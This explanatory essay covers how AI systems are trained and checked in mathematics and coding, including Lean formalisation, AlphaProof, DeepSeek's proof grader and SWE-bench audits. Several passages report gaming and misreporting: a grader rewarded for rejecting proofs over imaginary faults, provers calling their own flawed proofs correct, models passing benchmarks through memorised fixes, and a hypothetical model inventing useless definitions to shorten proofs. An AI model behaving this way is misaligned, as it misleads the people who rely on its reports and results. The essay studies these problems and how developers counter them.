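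AI-written proofs vary far more in length. Kung and colleagues used their system to turn roughly 20 pages of argument, on part of a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, into just over 5,000 lines of Lean. At 40 lines a page, that is about six times as long. Buzzard says that the Fermat proof covers thousands of pages of literature. If we assume 5,000 pages, the formal version is 67 times as long. Research papers can also need far less code than the Fermat proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports formalising seven theorems from two papers, on problems posed by Paul Erdős, in about 27,000 lines.

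### AlphaProof

Human-written Lean was too scarce to train a strong model by imitation. A model can learn without existing proofs by attempting problems and having Lean check the results, but this requires many formal problems. Developers get these through autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces the approach to early experiments in which language models, given a few examples, translated competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. The translated problems then helped improve a theorem-proving system.

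AlphaProof did the same on a vast scale. The procedure, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describe it, was roughly this:

1. DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions.
2. A version of its Gemini model, fine-tuned for translation, turned them into Lean statements. The training set came to 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for each original.
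3. A second model tried to prove or disprove each statement. It searched through possible proof steps in Lean, using the AlphaZero algorithm that had earlier learned chess and Go.
4. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the software used it to reinforce the model, which could then solve harder problems.
5. Faced with a difficult competition problem, the system generated variations on it and trained on those until it found a full solution.

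Translation errors do limited damage in training. Suppose Gemini had mistranslated Fermat's Last Theorem by allowing a, b and c to be zero. The result would be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it would still be an exact statement, and a model that disproved it would be correctly rewarded. At the olympiad, a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the six problems by hand.

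At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

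DeepMind paid for the translations and for weeks of training, and it hired Lean experts to advise. But in its announcement it also thanked the many contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible". The AI industry therefore did not pay for most of the verifier on which AlphaProof depended, which mathematicians had built for their own reasons. The early lead in mathematics also did not depend on Lean, since o1 and R1 achieved their competition results without it, and R1 learned from ordinary answer keys.

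### LEAP

AlphaProof was a specialised system, whereas *LEAP* shows how much a general-purpose model can do when it only has access to Lean while it works. Kung and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro with no further training in theorem proving. Their system first has the model write an informal proof, translate it into Lean and revise it in response to error messages. If that fails, the model drafts a plan that breaks the theorem into smaller claims, or lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem would follow from the lemmas, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each missing proof. The system then repeats this process for each lemma. It stores everything in a shared graph so that a lemma proved for one plan can be used in another.

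The test was Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had translated by hand. Kung and colleagues report an improvement from under 10% to 70%. The figure of under 10% fits Gemini's average success rate on a single attempt, which was 4.6% on the easier half and 0.2% on the harder half. With 128 separate attempts at each problem, Gemini solved 20.0% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half. LEAP solved 83.3% and 56.7%. LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates. Gemini solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

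Feedback and planning both helped. On the easier half, one attempt with up to 20 rounds of revision solved 36.6% of the problems, far more than 128 attempts without feedback did. Removing the shared graph cut LEAP's score on the harder half from 56.7% to 40.0%. Giving Gemini a correct informal proof to translate made almost no difference, which suggests its main difficulty was writing valid Lean rather than finding the idea. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically for Lean, gained nothing from the error messages. Reading such messages and fixing the fault is ordinary programming work, so training on code probably contributes something to results in formal mathematics.

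Lean could not do all the checking that LEAP's search needed. Lean's kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from a lemma even if the lemma only restates the theorem. LEAP therefore has a language model judge whether each plan makes the problem easier. Without this step, the system failed eight times on the Putnam problem that had taken it longest.

The results by subject are the most useful for comparing the two explanations. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory, but only one of the six easier geometry problems and one of the eight harder ones. Geometry is no less exact than algebra. All the tested systems did poorly on it, which Kung and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of formalising olympiad geometry in Lean without special tools. AlphaGeometry 2 had such tools, and could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years. This is good evidence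 for the investment explanation, because the results differed within the same subject when the tools were different.

Combinatorics is harder to explain in this way. LEAP solved all eight of the easier problems but only two of the eight harder ones, so a lack of tools can't fully explain the failures. AlphaProof had trouble with combinatorics too. Perhaps the library contains less of what these problems need, or perhaps their solutions are harder to find. If the solutions are harder to find, even a perfect checker doesn't help until the model starts to succeed.

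Other systems combine general and specialised models. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a DeepMind agent that keeps a population of incomplete proofs, has Gemini modify them, and calls AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The agent solved nine of Erdős's problems, and LEAP has since solved the same nine with Gemini alone.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof existed only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

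No referee could read the proof's 17 million lines. Volunteers instead spent a day on four narrower questions, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was the one in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two comparison programs confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. The official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could run and interfere with them.

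Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks in Waterloo. These confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results involved.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long, or 300,000 in a version meant for reading. The shorter version passed checks by six kernels in five hours. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original proof, so the length of an AI's first draft is a poor guide to how much formal text a theorem needs.

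Referees spent four years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture to reach 99% certainty, while checking the Riemann proof took a day and gave something closer to 100%. The check was fast because of earlier work. The formal statement was about three years old, and con-leche had been part of Lean for five weeks. A kernel doesn't measure how much a theorem teaches mathematicians, and understanding of the proof is coming more slowly. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen intermediate claims.

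### Wrong statements and missing definitions

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. Lean accepts this false statement as well-formed, and the mistake appears only when somebody tries to prove it. The problem is worse when the wrong statement is true but too weak, because Lean will then accept a proof of it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that people can even redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial claim looks like a famous theorem.

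Mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code, by the Xena Project's count. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Still, "checked in Lean" means little until a person who understands both the mathematics and the code has compared the theorem in the paper with the theorem in the code.

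The comparison is harder in some fields than in others. Mathlib already had every definition needed to state the Riemann hypothesis. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions and supporting code. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

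A developer who wanted exact rewards in algebraic geometry would therefore have to pay for definitions first, and for experts to check them. AI can now write the code quickly, but the result isn't necessarily a good library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about spending millions of dollars on formal proofs that nobody can build on. Their example is a project on sphere packing in eight dimensions, for which the company Math, Inc. produced a complete AI-written proof in February 2026. The mathematicians on the project tried to clean up the code but found it easier to throw it away and write their own, still with plenty of help from AI.

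## How does AI do in the parts of mathematics that no program can check?

Lean can check a proof only after somebody has written it in Lean's language, and most mathematicians still write theirs in ordinary prose. They also spend a good deal of time deciding what to prove, and nobody has a formal procedure for that. Mathematical tasks therefore range from trivial to nearly impossible to check. A rule can compare a final answer with a key, but a proof in prose needs a reader who can follow it, and it may take generations to learn whether a question or concept was worth having. Because the same companies train models on all of these tasks from the same textbooks and papers, mathematics is a good place to compare the two explanations.

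### From answers to proofs

Models trained on answer keys went from poor results to near-perfect scores on the AIME and similar competitions in one year, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

Proofs did not improve at the same pace. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and, when asked to judge a proof, accepted ones with obvious flaws. The reward explains much of this, because an answer key also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For many problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, an answer key is no use because the problem already states the result.

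The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

OpenAI's model worked in the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the contestants, without tools or internet access, according to an announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei that Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that three former medallists graded each proof for OpenAI and agreed on every one. The olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart,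 2025) reports a score of 35 out of 42, seven points more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned a year earlier with formal languages and far more time.

Neither model solved problem six, which was in combinatorics. OpenAI used a lot of computing power on it, and the model eventually replied that it had no answer. Alexander Wei thinks that hard combinatorics takes leaps of insight, while models do better on problems that they can solve in many small steps. One problem is thin evidence, but it suggests that gaps in Lean's library aren't the only reason AlphaProof and LEAP struggled with combinatorics, since a model that doesn't write in Lean got stuck too.

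### What the two companies said about training

OpenAI gave few details, and Noam Brown, who worked on the project, declined to describe the exact methods. Alexander Wei had been developing a new technique, and colleagues became interested when it produced gains on tasks that are hard to verify. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, saying the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". Tworek added that the same reinforcement learning system had produced OpenAI's general-purpose agent and the model that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest. The team avoided Lean because it wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics.

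DeepMind described more preparation specific to mathematics. Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques that use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. DeepMind also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general tips on olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 people by name for data and evaluations, so the result took a lot of skilled human work even though the model wrote no formal proofs.

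Neither company explained what computed the reward. It could have been a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output), a comparison with reference proofs, or something else. The olympiad's officials confirmed that DeepMind's answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

DeepSeek published its method in November 2025. Shao and colleagues first built a grader that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. They collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had an existing DeepSeek model write and revise the proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

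The grader was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score. Giving 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earned it 0.5. Because the reward depended only on the score, the grader could earn the full reward for rejecting a proof for the wrong reason. If a proof deserved 0 because of a mistake in its fifth step, for example, the grader could give it 0 over an imaginary mistake in the second step and still earn 1.

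To close the loophole, DeepSeek trained a second model to check the grader. Experts scored a set of the grader's written analyses, and the second model learned to predict those scores by checking whether each fault the grader reported was real and justified the grade. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The second model's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the grader had been trained to raise that score, so the rise is weak evidence by itself that the analyses improved.

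The third step was to train a prover. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the prover grade its own work and rewarded it for doing so honestly:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade × quality of its own analysis)

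The grader supplies the proof score. Accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two grades, and quality comes from the check on the analysis. If the response follows the required format and the analysis is as good as possible, the formula gives these rewards:

| Quality of the proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
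| Small errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that fails gets about a quarter of the full reward if it reports the failure and nothing if it reports success. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults in its proof before finishing.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek therefore had the grader read each new proof many times. An objection counted only if most of the second model's checks confirmed it. A proof with enough confirmed objections got a low score, and a proof with none got a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring.

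Repeated reading gives a grader a much better chance of catching a subtle error if the readings are independent. If each reading has a 10% chance of catching the error, 64 readings have a 99.9% chance. But if the grader can't recognize that type of error, the additional readings don't help.

The finished model used the same idea on competition problems. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts, rather than the grader, assessed the final proofs. The model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90 but could not check each proof 64 times.

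DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but ten months later it had built a working grader for them from expert scores and a great deal of computation. This is good evidence for the investment explanation. The grader is a trained model that can make mistakes, so its score is not a verifiable reward, but it was accurate enough to train on.

Mathematics itself also helped, because mathematicians largely agree on what a valid proof is, so experts could give DeepSeek consistent scores. OpenAI's three medallists agreed on every proof, which three literary critics would be unlikely to do with a set of poems. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence about other fields with agreed standards than about fields where experts disagree.

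### Were formal checkers necessary?

Proof assistants seem not to have been necessary for olympiad problems. Shao and colleagues describe a method for training DeepSeek's model that doesn't use one. They also note that Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six 2025 problems, so neither approach had a clear advantage that year. However, DeepSeek's model had already learned from examples of reasoning in mathematics and code, and some of its skill at proofs may have come from those examples.

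OpenAI's and DeepMind's results are harder to interpret. A model that writes in English at the olympiad may still have practised on Lean proofs during training. DeepMind had its own Lean system, and "theorem-proving data" could mean proofs in natural or formal language. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether informal checking had now matched or overtaken formal checking, Brown said this was not the right conclusion.

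Research problems are a harder test, because nobody has a reference solution and a proof may run to hundreds of pages. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026) reported that the best model had answered six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly. Two months later OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi), the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model formalised them only afterwards.

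The local smoothing conjecture was also proved first and formalized afterward. Christopher Sogge proposed it in 1991. It says that a wave can be extremely concentrated only briefly, so it is much more spread out at a typical moment than when it is most concentrated. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that its models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. By the same account, the proof also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

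The dates suggest that the models could find a proof of this difficulty before anyone had a formal version of it. The models may still have used Lean along the way, for example to test individual steps, and OpenAI may have trained them on millions of formal proofs. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later existed as Lean code before anyone had written it up as a paper.

Formal checking still gives an assurance of correctness that a human reader or a model judge can't easily provide. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, when readers had hardly begun checking, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, nearly 5% of the total. Errors can also spread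 from one paper to another. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed.

If a model can translate a difficult proof into Lean in a day, the distinction between formal and ordinary proofs matters less for training. Developers could let a model reason in English and use Lean to catch the mistakes that a model judge misses. They would still need the right definitions, which Lean's library lacks for some fields.

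### Do models mainly find counterexamples?

Some proven results are easier to check than others. For example, the number 9 is enough to refute the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. If AI did best where checking is easiest, we might expect it to be unusually good at finding counterexamples.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) observed in August that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems with counterexamples, including the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture. Dwarkesh Patel also used the unit distance conjecture as an example of AI making a discovery by connecting existing ideas.

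OpenAI's October release does not fit the pattern. Leech and colleagues found only 78 counterexamples among its 372 results (21%), and most were general proofs. The most famous result since then is also a proof, which settled the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the hypothesis as arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The famous early cases were probably too few to show what AI is good at.

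Any such count depends on what qualifies as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is hard to define. Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. It therefore refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, so a purely logical definition would count it as a counterexample, though no mathematician would. A counterexample may also need a long proof that it has the required property. Still, a share of about a fifth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mostly searching for objects that are easy to check. Finding out whether AI relies on counterexamples more than people do would take a similar count of human results.

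### Choosing what to ask

People had already posed all these problems. In August 2026 the philosopher Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that posing problems is a separate skill from solving them, and perhaps a more important one. There are more possible one-line statements than particles in the observable universe. If a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond but had to work through the possibilities one at a time, it would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Even a perfect judge of which questions are interesting would not solve this, because it would need time to look at each one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

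Ord also argues that a yes-or-no question contains almost all the information in the theorem that answers it. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question takes 199 and the answer adds one. But this measures only the length of the statement, which is a poor guide to where the hard work lies. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line but took more than three centuries to prove.

Ord argues that nobody has a good benchmark for asking mathematical questions, so developers also lack good training data and a verifiable reward for it. He sees little reason to expect models to have this skill, unless they picked it up from reading mathematics or learning to prove things. He says there is very little evidence either way, and he accepts that AI may acquire the skill soon.

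Tao (2026) points out that questions are easy to generate. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach us nothing. Tao worries that mathematicians are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them, and compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Developers who train AI on open problems would face the same shortage.

Training on proofs may still teach some of the missing skill. Patel asks whether people invent general concepts only because they help with hard problems, in which case a model rewarded for hard proofs should learn to invent them too. The local smoothing proof gives this some support, because its key step was a newly constructed equation. But a device that helps with one proof may not be a concept that other mathematicians will want to use, and the history of Galois theory shows how different the two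 can be.

### Galois theory

School pupils learn a formula for solving quadratic equations. Mathematicians had found formulas for equations of degree three and four by the sixteenth century, but nobody could find one for degree five. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes what happened next in the interview with Patel.

In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas depend on symmetry. The expression (a + b)(c + d) takes only three different values across the 24 ways to rearrange its four letters, which allows mathematicians to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To do the same for degree five, Lagrange needed an expression in five unknowns that takes only three or four values across all 120 arrangements, but no such expression exists. Lagrange neither proved this nor solved the original problem, but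 he had found the right way to think about it.

About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for equations of degree five. Évariste Galois, then a teenager, took Lagrange's idea further and studied the symmetries themselves. The academy rejected his papers, which were unclear and had incomplete proofs. He died after a duel at 20. About two decades later Joseph Liouville saw some value in the notes, and about two decades after that Camille Jordan wrote something like a modern account of group theory. The theory later helped physicists predict quarks.

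None of the rewards described so far would have given Galois much credit. A reward for settling the famous problem would have gone to Abel, who had already settled it with a proof that didn't lead to group theory. A reward based on expert opinion wouldn't have gone to Galois either, because the experts of the time rejected his papers, and a model judge trained on their decisions would probably have learned to do the same.

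Still, the wait is not always a century. Sanderson says that people recognised the value of Einstein's general relativity straight away. Galois's work was delayed partly because he wrote badly and died young, and partly because a small number of mathematicians needed years to work out its consequences. AI could do much of that work faster. It could not have shortened the wait for particle physics in the same way, because physicists first had to build accelerators and collect data.

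Money also plays some role, because companies have less reason to invest in conjectures and concepts than in proofs. Sanderson points out that OpenAI can announce that its model has disproved a named conjecture, but announcing that it had come up with a really good one would hardly impress anyone. Mathematicians have a similar problem with credit. Patel cites Bessis's argument, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, that theorems earn the recognition even when the definitions behind them were the real achievement. This did little harm while the same people usually produced both the theorems and the definitions.

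So it is difficult to say whether AI really is worse at choosing questions and concepts. The intrinsic explanation predicts slower progress there, but nobody can confirm that without a measure. Sanderson expects the first sign of progress to be a change in how mathematicians talk about the models, for instance if they start saying that the models help them decide what to work on.

He also suggests that developers might reward proofs for needing few ideas. A crude version would be easy in Lean, because a program can count the lines of a formal proof. A model could cheat by inventing a definition that shortens a single proof and is useless elsewhere, so the reward would have to cover many theorems. Even then, it could cover only theorems that somebody had already thought of. When Galois died, that would have excluded most of the uses of group theory, because they lay in subjects that did not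 yet exist.

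## Was code already checkable before AI developers trained on it?

Mathematicians built Lean's library for their own purposes, and AI developers later trained on it. Programmers have built far more material of this kind, because they need to find out whether their software works before anyone depends on it.

The most basic check is to run the program, which often takes seconds and needs no expert to watch. In many languages a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, first rejects anything that breaks the language's rules. Programmers also write unit tests, short programs that call one part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A test for a function that counts divisors might give it 360 and check that it returns 24. Large projects keep thousands of these tests and rerun them after each change, so programmers soon find out if fixing one feature has broken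 another.

Attempts are also easy to reset. Most projects use version control, software that stores every past state of the code along with who changed it and when. Programmers use it to undo mistakes and work in parallel. It also meets Karpathy's condition that a new attempt can start afresh, because a developer can copy a project as it stood on a past date and start a hundred attempts from that same copy.

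Existing software can even serve as an answer key. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, quotes a task from another benchmark in which a model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The verifier runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their answers and running times. The new version has to be at least 5,000 times faster on average. Although NetworkX wasn't written as an answer key, it supplies the expected answer for any network a tester generates.

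Code was already checkable partly because of its nature. A computer can execute a program but not a legal brief, so programmers found it worthwhile to automate their checks. Someone still had to write the tests and keep them up to date. AI developers didn't have to do most of that work themselves, but they did have to build a way to turn old projects into tasks.

### From a bug report to a training task

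The usual method comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. According to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, it contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, including 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy.

One of the SymPy problems began with a report about a function called nthroot_mod. Given three numbers a, n and p, the function looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. Take a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The remainder is 0, and x = 0 is a solution because 0⁵ is 0, but the function did not return it. SymPy's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into the project, accepted a fix that came with new tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explain how such an episode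 becomes a task:

1. The benchmark's builders copy the project as it stood just before the fix, so that the bug is back, and install the other software that it needs.
2. They select tests that fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, because these detect the bug. They also keep tests that pass both before and after, because these detect damage to other features.
3. The model receives the project and the text of the bug report. It sees neither the selected tests nor the human fix.
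4. When the model has finished, software runs both sets of tests on the changed code. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

In training, code gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, even if it passes 49 out of 50. That reward goes into the same formula as a score in mathematics.

Collecting tasks like this is largely automatic, but people have to identify the sound ones. For SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, puts the number of reviewers at 93. Three people reviewed each problem independently, and 500 problems passed, which works out to about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every problem kept. Still, 16 of the 500 would not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, for instance because a test needed the internet. Epoch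 AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history because a model could otherwise look up the human fix.

Companies that train on such tasks keep reworking them. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company tripled its number of training environments for the coding model SWE-2 and used earlier versions of the model to harden its verifiers again and again. The reward was

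R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ determines how heavily cost counts. If the penalty λC is 0.1 for a cheap attempt and 0.3 for an expensive one, a cheap success earns 0.9 and an expensive one 0.7. One side effect is that eight successful attempts at the same task can still earn different rewards, so the model has something to learn from a task it always solves, if only how to solve it with less work.

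Cognition further trained Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on code, and still raised its scores by five or six points on many benchmarks. Cognition changed the training algorithm and the data at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra environments.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

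OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 problems it did not audit are all sound. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that nobody had asked for. For example, the tests for one change to pylint, a tool that finds errors in Python code, import a function called get_annotation, a name that never appears in the bug report. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

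In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the description. In the SymPy task, for example, the human fix addressed three bug reports, but the model was given only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The tests have these faults because of where they came from. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, points out that contributors write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. A verifier for AI has to accept every correct change, including ones the contributor never thought of. Programmers had no reason to write tests that do this, so AI developers have to build them.

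OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems before. The projects are public, and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django problem when given only the problem's identifier.

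Memorization is especially useful when tests require details that the problem description doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django problem, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django.

Some of the measured progress in code therefore came from memorization, so code's true lead over other fields is probably somewhat smaller than the measured lead. Unfair tests have the opposite effect, because they lower scores by marking correct work as wrong. Nobody has worked out the net effect.

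OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, whose builders had also drawn tasks automatically from project histories. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model must be passing some broken tasks. Tests can be too weak as well as too strict, and for 9.4% of the tasks the human reviewers most often chose low test coverage as the fault, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass.

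Both kinds of fault do harm in training, and sampling more attempts doesn't help, because the same tests score every one.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Even faultless tests check only what code does when it runs. Maintainers also care how it is written, because they will have to read and change it later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that human maintainers wouldn't accept.

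The most recent comparison used SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into its project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

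The researchers divided each model's merge rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes judged fit to merge has an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers often objected to style or departures from a project's conventions, but some changes broke other code or did not properly fix the bug, so the tests had missed ordinary errors too.

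If the intrinsic explanation is right, merge rates should also be rising more slowly than test scores. They were estimated to be rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower rise. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the models could revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally would.

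Maintainers approved only 68% of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have changed since, and the reviewers lacked some of their usual automatic checks, but whether a fix should be merged is clearly less definite than whether it passes a test.

### Building a verifier for good code

FrontierCode is an attempt to compute the maintainer's decision. Lu and colleagues at Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks and grading criteria based on projects they maintain. The first version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks that each took more than 40 hours, or at least 6,000 hours of skilled work in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost at least $600,000, or $4,000 a task. At 40 hours each, the 7,655 contest problems for which DeepSeek generated tests would have taken about 150 working years.

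FrontierCode checks different qualities in different ways:

| Quality | Check |
|---|---|
| The change does what the task requires | Hidden tests, which a language model can first adapt to the names used in the solution |
| The rest of the project still works, builds and meets formatting rules | Commands that have to finish without an error |
| The model's own new tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they have to fail |
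| The change touches nothing it doesn't need to | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a model judge |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A model judge with written instructions |

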